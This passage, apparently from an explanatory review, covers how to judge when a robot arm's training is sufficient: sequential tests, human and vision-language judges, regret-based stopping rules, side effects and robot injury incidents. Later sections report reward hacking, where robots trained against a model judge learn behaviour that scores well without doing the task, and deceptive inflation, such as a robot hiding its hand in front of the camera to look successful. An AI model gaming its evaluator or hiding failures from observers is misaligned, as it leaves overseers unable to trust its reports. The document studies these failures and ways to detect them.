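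The researchers applied STEP to results they had already collected. Two versions of a towel-folding policy had succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. With STEP, the researchers could have identified the better version after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number of trials they chose. STEP was less useful when success rates were close. A robot put a carrot on a plate in 68% of 100 trials, and in 59% when the scene was more often cluttered. The test was inconclusive about whether the clutter had made a difference, and the researchers estimate that settling it would require setting the maximum at about 500 trials. The paper reports that STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential tests in a simulated comparison over three tasks.

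STEP treats a robot that almost finishes a task in the same way as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced N-SCORE, which also works with partial credit. Each trial gets a progress score between 0 and 1, and the evidence $X$ that the new policy is better starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\,\big(1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big)$$

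Here $r$ is the progress score, and $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each pair counts. The software has to choose $\xi$ before it receives the pair's scores. If $\xi$ is 0.5 and the new policy scores 0.8 against the other policy's 0.4, the evidence grows by 20%. The evaluator stops when the evidence reaches 20, for the same reason as with the mugs.

The researchers tried N-SCORE on data from five simulated tasks and five real-robot tasks in the Toyota study. The table shows the total number of trials each method needed, counting the full number of trials for any task it left undecided.

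| | Fixed number of trials | STEP, success or failure only | N-SCORE, progress scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

The paper's headline reductions in trials, up to 70% against a fixed number and up to 50% against sequential tests that use only success or failure, match its results on simulated tasks. On real robots the reductions were 43% and 24%. An older general-purpose test needed only 260 real trials when given the same progress scores, so most of the gain seems to come from the scores rather than the new test.

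Progress scores also change what the evaluator learns, from how often a policy succeeds to how far it gets on average. In an apple-slicing task, N-SCORE found after 29 trials of each policy that the new policy got further on average. Success counts could not separate the two policies even after 50. The success counts matter more to someone who needs the task completed.

### How laboratories use human judges

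A statistical test requires each trial to be judged a success or failure, and for large robot policies a person still often does the judging. The main risk is that the judge wants one policy to win. In the Toyota study, evaluators didn't know which policy was running. They set up a scene, ran every policy on it in random order, and used a transparent overlay of a reference image to put the objects back in place between runs. Each policy got 50 trials per task. The evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about milestones, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple, and the progress score was the share of milestones reached.

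The protocol still let evaluators decide when to end a real trial, while simulated trials had a time limit. Policies that had to turn a mug the right way up did better on the real robot than in simulation, but when the Toyota researchers applied the simulation's time limit to the real trials, success fell to a similarly low rate. Giving a robot more time can make it look better, so the woman should write down a time limit along with her definition of success.

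Other laboratories use finer scales. *FLORA* (2026) describes rubrics that list a task's steps in order and give two to five possible scores for each, with the maximum scores adding up to one. Grasping a mug, for example, might score 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), the people who wrote the rubric also did the scoring, with one person scoring every trial of a given task. Having one scorer keeps the standard consistent within a task, but nobody can tell whether that person is too generous.

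Judges generally agree well. Separate reviewers rechecked about 27% of the Toyota trials. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of the rechecked trials, and with 6.25% of the rubric answers. In *PROVE* (2026), two people judged the same 1,000 simulated attempts and agreed on 95.4%. *Eval-Actions* (2026) had ten experts rate videos of robots from 1 to 10, and each expert's ranking correlated at 0.91 on average with that of the other nine. However, the experts already knew whether the robot had succeeded, which makes agreement easier.

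A disagreement rate of 2.3% is low enough to tell a policy that succeeds 56% of the time from one that succeeds 92% of the time, but too high to confirm a failure rate of 1%. Confirming that would take 299 trials without a failure, and about seven of those verdicts would be disputed. A robot that fails 1% of the time would be expected to fail only about three times in that many trials. For very reliable robots, somebody has to check every recorded failure and a good share of the successes.

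In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities set their own tasks, ran two unidentified robot policies one after the other, scored each from 0 to 100, said which they preferred and explained why. They regularly gave both policies the same score but preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently. These preferences are useful feedback about how a robot comes across, but they also show that a robot can please a judge more without getting any more of the job done.

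### Why the better policy may not be good enough

Comparisons suit researchers because they cancel out the difficulty of the task. The Toyota researchers made their tasks hard, aiming for success rates of around 50%, and say that their relative results matter more than the absolute ones, which they could have raised or lowered by changing the tasks. The woman can't adjust the difficulty, which depends on her own mugs and shelf, and she needs to know how often the arm will fail with them.

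Comparing policies can't show how many successful trials justify stopping. The usual models of comparisons, like the one for exoskeleton gaits, predict the winner only from the difference between the two policies. If every policy became worse by the same amount, the predictions would stay the same. Vincent and colleagues make a similar point about the odds ratio, a common way to compare success rates. The odds ratio is 11 for two policies that succeed 99% and 90% of the time, and also for two that succeed 55% and 10% of the time.

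The leading policies of 2026 show how large the difference can be. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten policies on real robots. The best succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 trials, while people operating the same robots by remote control succeeded every time. Nguyen and colleagues collected 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. MolmoAct2 had the best record of the five specialised robot policies in all six categories of task. Its expected win rate against an average opponent was between 58% and 77%, counting a tie as half a win, but its success rate was between 6% and 13%.

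The policy that ranks first in one use may not rank first in another either. Of those five policies, π0.5 ranked last on one type of arm when it had not been trained on the tasks. After training on 100 demonstrations of each task, it ranked first on the same type of arm, though the two rankings used different tasks.

Ranking policies also takes many comparisons. A ranking needed about 1,100 comparisons to put 90% of pairs of policies in the same order as the full results did, and about 4,800 to reach 95%. Choosing the most informative pairs cut the number needed for 90% to between 400 and 500. By contrast, 299 trials without a failure are enough to show that one policy fails no more than 1% of the time.

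Of five policies tested on a humanoid robot, the best had an average progress score of 23.2% over five tasks, which included folding a towel and hanging up keys. It completed none of its 125 trials, so by the formula used for the mugs, its success rate on those tasks is probably no higher than 2.4%.

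## Letting the robot or a model decide that training is sufficient

Showing that an arm drops no more than about one mug in 20 takes 59 trials without a drop, and a person needs most of an hour to judge them. Software could take over part of this work. The robot could estimate from its teacher's demonstrations whether it needs more, or a second model could monitor the robot's trials and classify each as a success or failure.

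### A robot that estimates its own regret

Trinh and colleagues propose ending the teaching when the robot's regret is probably small. To estimate the regret, the software keeps a probability for each reward function the teacher may have in mind and checks the robot's policy against many of them.

As in the method for preference questions, the reward is a sum of known features $\phi$ with unknown weights $w$, so $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. After a set of demonstrations $D$, the probability of a reward function is

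$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \times \prod_{\text{choices in } D} \frac{\exp[\beta\, Q_R(s,a)]}{\sum_{a'} \exp[\beta\, Q_R(s,a')]}$$

$Q_R(s,a)$ is the total reward that $R$ would give for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acting as well as possible. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the teacher picks the better action. Suppose there are only two candidates for $R$, equally likely at first. Under the first, a mug in the middle of the shelf is worth 1 more than a mug at the end, and under the second it is worth 1 less. If $\beta$ is 2, the woman would choose the middle 88% of the time under the first candidate and 12% under the second. When she puts a mug in the middle, the first candidate becomes about seven times as likely as the second.

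With 100 sampled reward functions, the rule works like this:

1. The teacher gives a demonstration, and the software updates the probabilities.
2. It finds the most probable reward function and gives the robot the best policy for it.
3. It draws 100 reward functions at random, so that likelier ones come up more often.
4. It calculates the regret of the robot's policy under each one, as a share of the gap between the best policy and random movement.
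5. It sorts the 100 regrets from smallest to largest. If the 99th is no higher than the threshold $\varepsilon$, teaching stops. Otherwise the robot asks for another demonstration.

The software uses the 99th regret because it needs a safe estimate of the 95% quantile, the value that regret stays below with 95% probability. A sample of 100 might by chance contain too few bad cases. Each sampled regret has a 95% chance of falling below the true quantile $q$, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. The $j$th regret in sorted order, $Z_j$, is above $q$ if at most $j-1$ of the samples are below it:

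$$P(Z_j > q) = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \binom{100}{i}\, 0.95^{\,i}\, 0.05^{\,100-i}$$

This probability is only 38% for the 95th regret, the obvious choice. It is 88.2% for the 98th and 96.3% for the 99th, so the 99th is the first that bounds the quantile with at least 95% confidence. With fewer than 59 samples, even the largest regret would not bound it with that confidence, for the same reason that the woman needs 59 clean trials. However, the robot doesn't have to move to produce a sample.

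If the threshold is 0.1 and the 99th regret is 0.35 after four demonstrations, the robot's policy still performs poorly under some plausible reward functions, so the robot requests more demonstrations. If the 99th regret falls to 0.08 after seven demonstrations, the robot stops requesting them.

### How well the rule works

The researchers tested the rule in four simulated tasks: crossing a grid, driving in traffic, landing a spacecraft and steering around a pit of lava. They had chosen the reward functions themselves, so they could calculate the robot's true regret when it stopped.

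The researchers compared their rule with two simpler ones. The first stops training once the policy no longer changes. The second sets aside one in every few demonstrations for testing and stops training when the policy would choose the teacher's action in all the test demonstrations. They scored the rules with F1, a measure that falls when a robot stops with too much regret or fails to stop when its regret is low enough.

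The regret rule scored significantly higher than waiting for the policy to stop changing. That simpler rule needed slightly fewer demonstrations in the grid and driving tasks, with a median difference of 12%, but it often stopped too soon. Using held-out demonstrations gave an F1 score that was not significantly different from the regret rule's. However, the robot couldn't learn from the demonstrations it had set aside, so the regret rule needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations in the grid and driving tasks.

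Older guarantees required far more demonstrations. In a set of grid tasks, one needed 1,624,056 to reach a regret threshold of 0.1 with 95% confidence, and another needed 3,654,126. At one a minute, day and night, the smaller number would take about three years. Even at a threshold of 0.5, halfway between perfect and random, the lower of the two requirements was 64,963. But the older guarantees assume less. They hold whatever weights the teacher has in mind, while the Bayesian rule also relies on its starting probabilities and on a model of how people choose.

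That model still worked with some poor demonstrations. With simulated teachers, the rule's accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of the demonstrations were poor, but the rate at which it wrongly classified the teaching as sufficient passed 5% when about 20% were poor.

Eleven people then taught the robot online in the grid and driving tasks, without knowing which rule would end each session. The threshold was 0.3.

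| | Regret rule | Policy stopped changing | Held-out demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of situations demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid: rating of the result, out of 5 | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of situations demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: rating of the result, out of 5 | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The regret rule needed significantly fewer demonstrations. Ratings did not differ significantly between the rules, but 11 people are too few to show that they were equally satisfied with each. The rule still worked although between 8% and 14% of the participants' demonstrations were not the best available. It also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from simulated teachers, who picked situations at random. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people chose more informative situations.

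None of these tests used a physical robot. To apply the rule, the software has to work out the best policy for every sampled reward function after every demonstration, which is manageable on a small grid but much harder for an arm that works from camera images. The software also calculates regret using the robot's model of how the world behaves. If that model doesn't include slippery glazes, the estimate won't account for mugs that slip. Like the rule for ending preference questions, this one mainly measures how well the robot has learned what the teacher wants.

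### What the teacher still has to decide

With this rule, the teacher doesn't have to predict when the robot has had enough demonstrations, but Trinh and colleagues still leave the user to choose the threshold $\varepsilon$ and the confidence level. The threshold is harder to choose than it looks. Suppose the reward is the number of mugs shelved, the best policy shelves all of them, and random movement shelves none. A threshold of 0.1 then allows the arm to miss one mug in ten.

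The same threshold can be much looser when random movement does damage. If the best policy scores 10 and an arm that moves randomly and smashes mugs scores −90, the gap is 100, and a regret of 0.1 allows a policy that scores 0, which the teacher might consider worthless. Another version of the rule avoids this by comparing the robot with an existing policy and stopping when the new policy is, with high confidence, better by a chosen percentage. This suits a household that already has a usable arm, if the woman can say how much better she needs it to be.

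Somebody must also choose the features. Suppose the woman wants the mug in the middle of the shelf and the arm kept clear of her laptop, but the robot's features describe only where the mug ends up. Although she steers around the laptop in every demonstration, every reward function the software can consider gives the detour and the direct route the same value, so the software can't learn from the detour. The robot learns to put mugs in the middle by the shortest route, which passes over the laptop.

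This policy is close to perfect under all 100 sampled reward functions, so the 99th regret is near 0 and the teaching stops. By her standards, the best policy scores 10 and the robot's scores 6. If random movement scores 0, the true regret is 0.4. More demonstrations would make things worse, because the robot would become more confident without learning about the laptop. The 95% applies only if the software can represent her real reward function. Trinh and colleagues call this assumption strong, but consider it realistic given recent progress in matching robots' features to people's.

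### Showing the teacher what the robot expects

A robot that is confidently wrong can still reveal its mistake if it makes a prediction that the teacher can check. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) builds such predictions into the demonstrations. When the teacher picks up an object, the robot indicates where it expects the object to go before the teacher puts it in the right place. Simon, by contrast, revealed what it had learned only when its teacher stopped to test it or it asked a question.

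The robot keeps probabilities over reward functions in much the same way as before. It averages over them to get the probability $P(a \mid s)$ that the teacher will take each action, then signals the likeliest one, $\hat a$, at a speed that reflects its confidence:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a P(a \mid s) \qquad v = v_{\max}\, P(\hat a \mid s)$$

If the robot gives the left-hand bin a probability of 70%, it turns towards that bin at 70% of its top speed.

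The researchers first tried this online with 87 people, who taught a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring in the bin of the same shape. Everyone taught the character once without the signal and then once with it. For some people, the character started with a strong bias towards the nearest bin. With the signal, these people gave more examples from the outer ring, where the bias was wrong, and the character ended up sorting more accurately.

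For other teachers, the character had no feature for shape, so it could never learn the outer-ring rule. Without the signal, these teachers overestimated how well it had learned the rule, but the signal made their estimates much more accurate. They also gave more examples with the signal, because they kept trying to teach the rule until they realised it was impossible. Despite the extra examples, the character sorted slightly worse.

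The second study used a real robot, a PR2, which turned its head towards the bin it expected. The researchers didn't explain the gaze to the 17 students who taught the robot. Nine students understood the gaze, while the other eight thought the robot was nodding or looking where the object had come from. With the nine who understood, the robot learned better when it used the gaze, and the students judged more accurately how well it had learned the inner-ring rule. Neither improvement occurred with the other eight.

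Yet both groups said the gaze made it easier to know when to stop teaching. The eight who had misread it were more comfortable with the decision but no better informed, and any display that makes a robot look attentive could have the same effect. Neither group gave significantly fewer examples. Everyone taught without the gaze first, so practice may explain some of the differences. Huang and colleagues treat the results as trends because the sample was so small.

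Almost nobody noticed that the robot's head moved at different speeds. In the online study, people taught equally well when the speed was constant, although they tended to overestimate what the robot had learned. A number or a spoken "I'm not sure" might convey confidence better.

With a similar signal, the arm would point to where it would put a mug or a bowl when the woman picks one up. She would find out that it would put bowls on the mug shelf without watching it do so. But the pointing would not show whether the arm can hold on to what it picks up.

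### Models that judge the trials

Someone or something has to judge real trials to find out whether the arm can hold on to the mug, and robots are poor at judging their own. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined 500 simulated trials flagged as successes for each of two tasks. In one task 47.6% were actually failures, and in the other 31.8%. The simulation varied the friction and position of the objects, so these rates apply to a difficult test, not to robots in general.

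A vision-language model can give a second opinion, based on video, on whether an attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), the widest comparison so far, tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections, 12 of them recorded with real robots. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing would score 50%. No model exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated.

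The study didn't include the newest models. Chen tested them and found that they lost accuracy in unfamiliar settings, as Chen's own model had. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 74% and 79% on attempts from other laboratories and robots. Chen's model, which had extra training on robot videos, did no better on those attempts than the model it was built from.

Extra training can even make a model worse at telling success from failure. All five specialised detectors in *FailBench* scored below the general models they were trained from, though two were only slightly lower. One of the five, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the attempts in its original test were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well. On a balanced set of 60 attempts, RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes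 as failures.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. In *OSCAR* (2026), a model agreed with people on 78 of 100 videos of real robots, and in most of its errors it rejected a success. *Guardian* (2025) describes a detector that accepts failures more often than it rejects successes.

| Judge | Successes it recognised | Failures it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| The model in *OSCAR* | 66% | 90% |
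| *Guardian*, when the robot carried out a task | 91% | 76% |
| RoboFAC-7B, as tested by Navasardyan and colleagues | 7% | 100% |

An automated judge wastes the teacher's time when it rejects successes and can end the teaching too early when it passes failures. Suppose the teacher has it judge 59 trials, checks every failure it reports, and trusts every success. If it reports no failures and would have caught them all, the arm's failure rate is probably no higher than 5%. If it catches only 76% of failures, the same result allows a failure rate of up to about 6.5%, and if it catches 40%, up to about 12%.

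The last figure is realistic for some recordings. Gemini 3 Flash detected 12 of 30 staged kitchen failures in one run and 17 of the same 30 in another with different settings. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the reasoning that another model, Gemma 4, produced before its answers, and found that it tended to default to success without proof of failure. In one video, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, leaving the bowl empty, but the model described the apple as clearly visible inside it. In another, grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera while two other views showed them on the table, and the model again answered "success". Longer reasoning did not fix this, since the model's wrong answers came with more reasoning on average than its right ones.

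When software cropped the video to the part of the scene that decided the outcome, Gemini's balanced accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.7%. Pointing a camera at the edge of the shelf might similarly improve judgements about the mugs. The models used only images. Some of the datasets also recorded force or sound, which might reveal a loose grip that a camera cannot show.

The woman could measure a judge's mistakes in her own kitchen by labelling some trials herself. If it passes a share $t$ of real successes and a share $f$ of real failures, and it passes a share $q$ of all new trials, the arm's success rate is roughly

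$$s = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

With the judge in *OSCAR*, $t$ is 0.66 and $f$ is 0.10. If that judge passed 60% of her trials, the arm's actual success rate would be about 89%. This estimate is only as accurate as these two rates, which were measured on 50 successes and 50 failures in other people's laboratories. Even the overall agreement of 78 in 100 has a 95% interval of 69% to 85%. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) find that papers often omit such intervals, and point out that an agreement rate holds only for the kind of trial on which it was measured.

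### When the robot trains against its judge

When a judge also supplies the reward during training, the robot produces a different kind of trial, because it learns to do whatever the judge scores highly, even when the high score is a mistake.

Average accuracy still matters. Lee and colleagues found that in simulated tasks, models that scored attempts more accurately tended to train robots that performed better (correlation 0.83). On real robots, their model, RoboReward-8B, trained better policies than a general robotics model from Google, but human scores produced better policies than either.

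But a judge can be accurate on average and still teach the wrong behaviour. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores robot videos. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the arm also opened the upper drawer by mistake 10.9 points more often. When the reward came instead from the simulator's record of whether the right drawer had opened, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. RoboReward-8B had much the same effect as Robometer.

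The researchers then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Opened only the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Anyone who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement. Robometer's overall accuracy was misleading too. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong-drawer one. The overall figure was higher because most failures were trials in which the arm achieved very little, which are easy to mark down.

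The mathematics of this kind of training explains why both outcomes grew. If all trials with the same outcome get the same score, the ideal result of training is

$$\text{new share} \propto \text{old share} \times e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training holds the policy to its original behaviour. Suppose 17% of trials open the right drawer, 14% open the wrong one and 69% achieve little. The judge gives the first two kinds 0.8 and the third 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the right drawer's share rises to 26% and the wrong drawer's to 21%. A mistake can therefore become more common even if the judge never prefers it to success. It only has to score better than the trials it replaces.

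Someone can therefore predict the problem before training by sorting the starting policy's failures by type and checking whether any type scores well above the average. Luo and colleagues used this reasoning on a second task, stacking a red cube on a block, and correctly predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. In that arrangement, stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. They also found a way to fix the drawer task. Before scoring each trial, software redrew the video with the objects that the instruction didn't name back in their original places, so the arm earned nothing for moving them. On the real arm, wrong-drawer failures then stayed at 10.8%.

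The risk is greater when a robot starts from random movement and learns only from a judge's score. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 tasks, most of them simulated. Robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on five with Gemini 3 Pro. In most of the failures, the robot had found behaviour that the judge scored highly even though it didn't complete the task. With a model that the researchers trained as a judge, robots reached the same success rate on 24 tasks. When robots failed with this model, it more often detected that they hadn't succeeded but gave scores too flat or noisy to learn from. This kind of failure is much safer when the score decides when to stop, because a low score doesn't end the teaching.

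If a judge has helped to train a robot, its approval is weak evidence that the training is finished. Wan and colleagues propose scoring the policy before and after training with a panel of other judges that played no part in it:

$$\text{share of the gain confirmed} = \frac{\text{gain according to the panel}}{\text{gain according to the training judge}}$$

If the training judge's pass rate rises from 40% to 90% and the panel's rises from 40% to 60%, the panel's results support two fifths of the improvement. The panel could miss the same errors as the training judge, particularly if all its members are similar models. Someone standing next to the robot would notice at once that it had opened the wrong drawer, so a person should watch at least a sample of the trials the judges pass.

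## How behaviour that satisfies its teacher can still be dangerous

A robot arm can shelve every mug to its teacher's satisfaction and still hurt someone or damage something. The teacher may be unable to see what makes the behaviour dangerous, or the dangerous situation may never have come up during teaching. She may be watching the mug and miss damage to the laptop beside it. The person at risk may be her child, who had no say in whether the arm was good enough, or she may get hurt while the arm is still learning.

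### A hand in front of the camera

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots using people's comparisons of short video clips. Software estimated a reward function that would explain the people's choices, and the robots practised to maximise that reward. OpenAI's post about the same work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

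The robot could earn reward for the wrong behaviour without knowing what a camera or a person was. On a flat video, a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it, and people rewarded the robot when they mistook one for the other. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the robots' interactions, because the estimated reward function replaced the person's judgement the rest of the time. If people misread a few clips, their mistake could therefore affect a great deal of practice that nobody watched.

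The team fixed this particular problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped people judge depth. The post doesn't report how often the trick fooled people or how long it took anyone to notice. Someone standing beside a real arm could lean over and look, but people often judge robots from video, which doesn't always show whether an attempt succeeded.

### Rewarded for looking successful

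Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a general theory of this mistake. Let $G(x)$ be how good a trial $x$ really is. The person sees only part of the trial, $o$, and gives each possible version of events a probability $B(x \mid o)$. To her, the trial is worth

$$G_{\text{obs}} = \sum_{x} B(x \mid o)\, G(x)$$

Ordinary training from comparisons assumes that the teacher saw everything. Given enough comparisons, it produces the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, even if another policy has a higher average $G$.

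Suppose a mug safely on the shelf is worth 10 to the woman and a mug hanging over the edge is worth 0. The arm can put mugs down in full view, or it can reach across so that its forearm hides the edge. The second way is clumsier. But when she can't see the edge and hears no crash, she is 90% sure the mug is fine, so she expects every such trial to be worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

| | In full view | Behind the forearm |
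|---|---|---|
| Mugs safely on the shelf | 70% | 50% |
| True average value | 7 | 5 |
| Average value as she sees it | 7 | 9 |

Her feedback will train the arm to hide the edge. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, which means that the robot's policy looks better than the best policy and makes the person overestimate it more than she would the best policy. They define deception by its effect on beliefs, so the term doesn't imply that the arm intends anything.

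More scepticism would protect her. If she assumed that fewer than 70% of hidden mugs were safe, placing them in full view would look better to her, so her estimate could be far from the true figure of 50% and she would still teach the right thing. But scepticism can also teach the wrong thing. Suppose 95% of mugs are safe at the back of the shelf, where she can't see them, and 80% are safe at the front, where she can. If she assumes that only 60% of the mugs she can't see are safe, the arm learns to use the front, although the back is safer. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, because the robot gives up real value to make its success visible.

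The paper proves that, in its model, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't also look best. The proof assumes that what happens fully determines what the person sees. It describes where training would end up with unlimited comparisons, and doesn't establish how often real robots get there.

Their experiments used a simulated software assistant that could hide error messages, not a robot. In four test settings, standard training never found the best policy. A version given an exact account of what the person could see, and what she would believe about the rest, found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. Nobody could give a kitchen arm such an exact account of the woman's beliefs. The researchers also note that the gap between $G$ and $G_{\text{obs}}$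 would vanish if the person already knew exactly how the policy behaved, but she is watching the robot to learn how it behaves.

With the mugs, she can catch most of what she misses from her chair by walking over to the shelf before she responds. If that takes too long, she can do it for a random sample of trials. If the sample turns out worse than the trials looked from her chair, that is a sign of trouble.

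A person judging a robot by watching it cannot see how hard its arm can push, whatever the viewing angle. Landymore, in *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*, mentions a whistleblower at the robot maker Figure AI who warned that its humanoids were strong enough to crush a human skull. The whistleblower said one had malfunctioned, narrowly missed an employee and left a deep gash in a refrigerator's steel door. The allegation is second-hand, but a robot that strong could still give a perfectly gentle demonstration.

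### Situations that never came up

A run of clean trials can easily miss a rare failure in the conditions the teacher tested, and it reveals even less about situations the trials didn't include. In an empty room, a robot that stops for people looks the same as one that ignores them. *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, describes a robot in a shopping mall that hit a child in the face with its arm and carried on dancing. According to the entry, the robot hadn't detected the child. A teacher could have watched the same dance many times in an empty hall without seeing this problem.

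An accident in February 2026 may have had a similar cause. Landymore describes a video of a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, losing its balance in front of a crowd in China. A man who seemed to be its operator tried to catch it. The robot thrashed its limbs as it hit the ground and struck him in the nose. Eren Chen, who shared the video and says he works for another robot company, blamed a policy trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall. If he is right, anyone who judged that policy on an empty floor would have been pleased to see the robot get up quickly, even though the same movements become dangerous when someone bends down to help.

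Successful walks also don't rule out a fall. Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* reports that Iron, a humanoid made by the carmaker XPeng, fell forward in front of hundreds of spectators at its first public demonstration. XPeng responded that Iron had completed normal walking multiple times. A robot that falls once in 30 walks could still complete many walks normally.

### Damage that nobody was rating

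If a teacher rates only how well a robot arm sets down a mug, the rating doesn't cover what the arm brushes against on the way. Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2026) studied such side effects in *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*. In their main experiment, a Kinova arm with seven joints carried a plush toy and a rigid box across a table to two bins, past obstacles that included a glass vase. The arm's original reward depended only on the delivery, so the arm took the shortest path. Hitting something fragile with the box counted as a severe side effect, with a penalty of 10. Hitting something fragile with the toy, or something sturdy with the box, counted as mild, with a penalty of 5.

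Their method gets the arm to ask about side effects, and chooses both where to ask and how:

1. Software groups similar situations, such as those in which the arm is holding the box near a fragile object.
2. It picks situations to ask about, with more from the groups where its earlier predictions were most wrong.
3. It chooses a form of question. The person may approve or reject an action, pick the safer of two, correct the arm by hand, or demonstrate a safe movement. The choice depends on how much the answer should teach the arm, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to give it.
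4. It updates its predictions of harm, and plans a new route that avoids the penalties.

It repeats these steps until it uses up its allowance of questions or its predictions come close enough to the answers. The measure of closeness is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{l} p(l) \log \frac{p(l)}{q(l)}$$

where $l$ is harmless, mild or severe, $p$ is the share of each in the person's answers and $q$ is the share in the arm's predictions. If the person calls a quarter of the actions severe and the rest harmless, and the arm predicted one in ten severe, $D$ is about 0.09. When the shares match, it is 0.

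Thirty people aged 18 to 72 each taught the arm in four ways.

| How the arm asked | Average penalty | Rating of its competence, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose both the situation and the form of question | 3.83 | 7.04 |
| Older method, which chose the form from a model of how reliably the person answers | 5.00 | 6.68 |
| Chose the situation, but always asked for a demonstration | 10.50 | 5.88 |
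| Chose the form, but asked about random situations | 11.55 | 5.88 |

The full method cut the penalty by 64% compared with demonstrations alone and by 67% compared with random situations. Its lead over the older method is much less certain, because the average penalty of 3.83 has a standard error of 1.21, about the size of the gap. All four versions learned from feedback on side effects, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage the questions prevented in total. An average penalty of 3.83 means that some arms still hit things.

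People rated the more careful arms as more competent. But the two worst versions each had an average penalty higher than that for one severe collision, and people who had just watched them work still rated them above the middle of the scale. These ratings were of competence, not safety, but a teacher who thinks an arm is fairly competent might well decide that its training is finished.

The simulations suggest how a robot can satisfy its teacher and still cause damage. In one of them, a robot crossed a city and could damage the grass. Without information about side effects, it reached its goal in an average of 36 moves. After learning to avoid damage, it needed 65. A teacher who rated only speed would have preferred the version that damaged the grass.

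Anand and colleagues assume that people's answers are accurate, and warn that biased feedback can lead to side effects. Their stopping rule has the same weakness, because it compares the arm's predictions with what the person said. If the person is thinking about the bowl and never objects to the arm passing over her laptop, $D$ can fall to zero while the laptop is still in danger. The researchers also gave the arm features for obstacles and fragility, so they had already guessed what kind of harm to look for.

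The questions may have helped simply by turning people's attention to safety. The woman can do something similar without any software by photographing the whole table before and after a few trials. Anything other than the mug that has moved is a side effect.

### When somebody else gets hurt

When a robot hurts a bystander, the injured person is not the one who was satisfied with its behaviour. On 12 November 2025, a kindergarten took its children to see the robots at a science museum in Xiangyang, China. *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 紫牛新闻, gives the mother's account of the security footage. The children stood around a humanoid robot that a staff member was controlling. It took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun, and its foot hit a five-year-old girl in the mouth. She needed stitches and eventually lost four teeth.

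China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) identifies the robot as a Unitree model and lists similar accidents. In February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path in a Chengdu shopping centre and knocked over an elderly spectator. In June, a robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi kicked a boy in the stomach. Neither place had a physical barrier. The boy wasn't seriously hurt, but according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*, his mother criticised the staff for responding slowly.

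At robot shows, the movements that please the customer can also endanger the audience. A high, fast kick close to the front row makes a better show than a slow one behind a fence. Similarly, a woman teaching a robot arm in her kitchen may prefer it to move briskly because she knows to keep her hands away from it. Her two-year-old doesn't know that and is also shorter, so a movement that passes safely in front of her chest may be level with the child's face.

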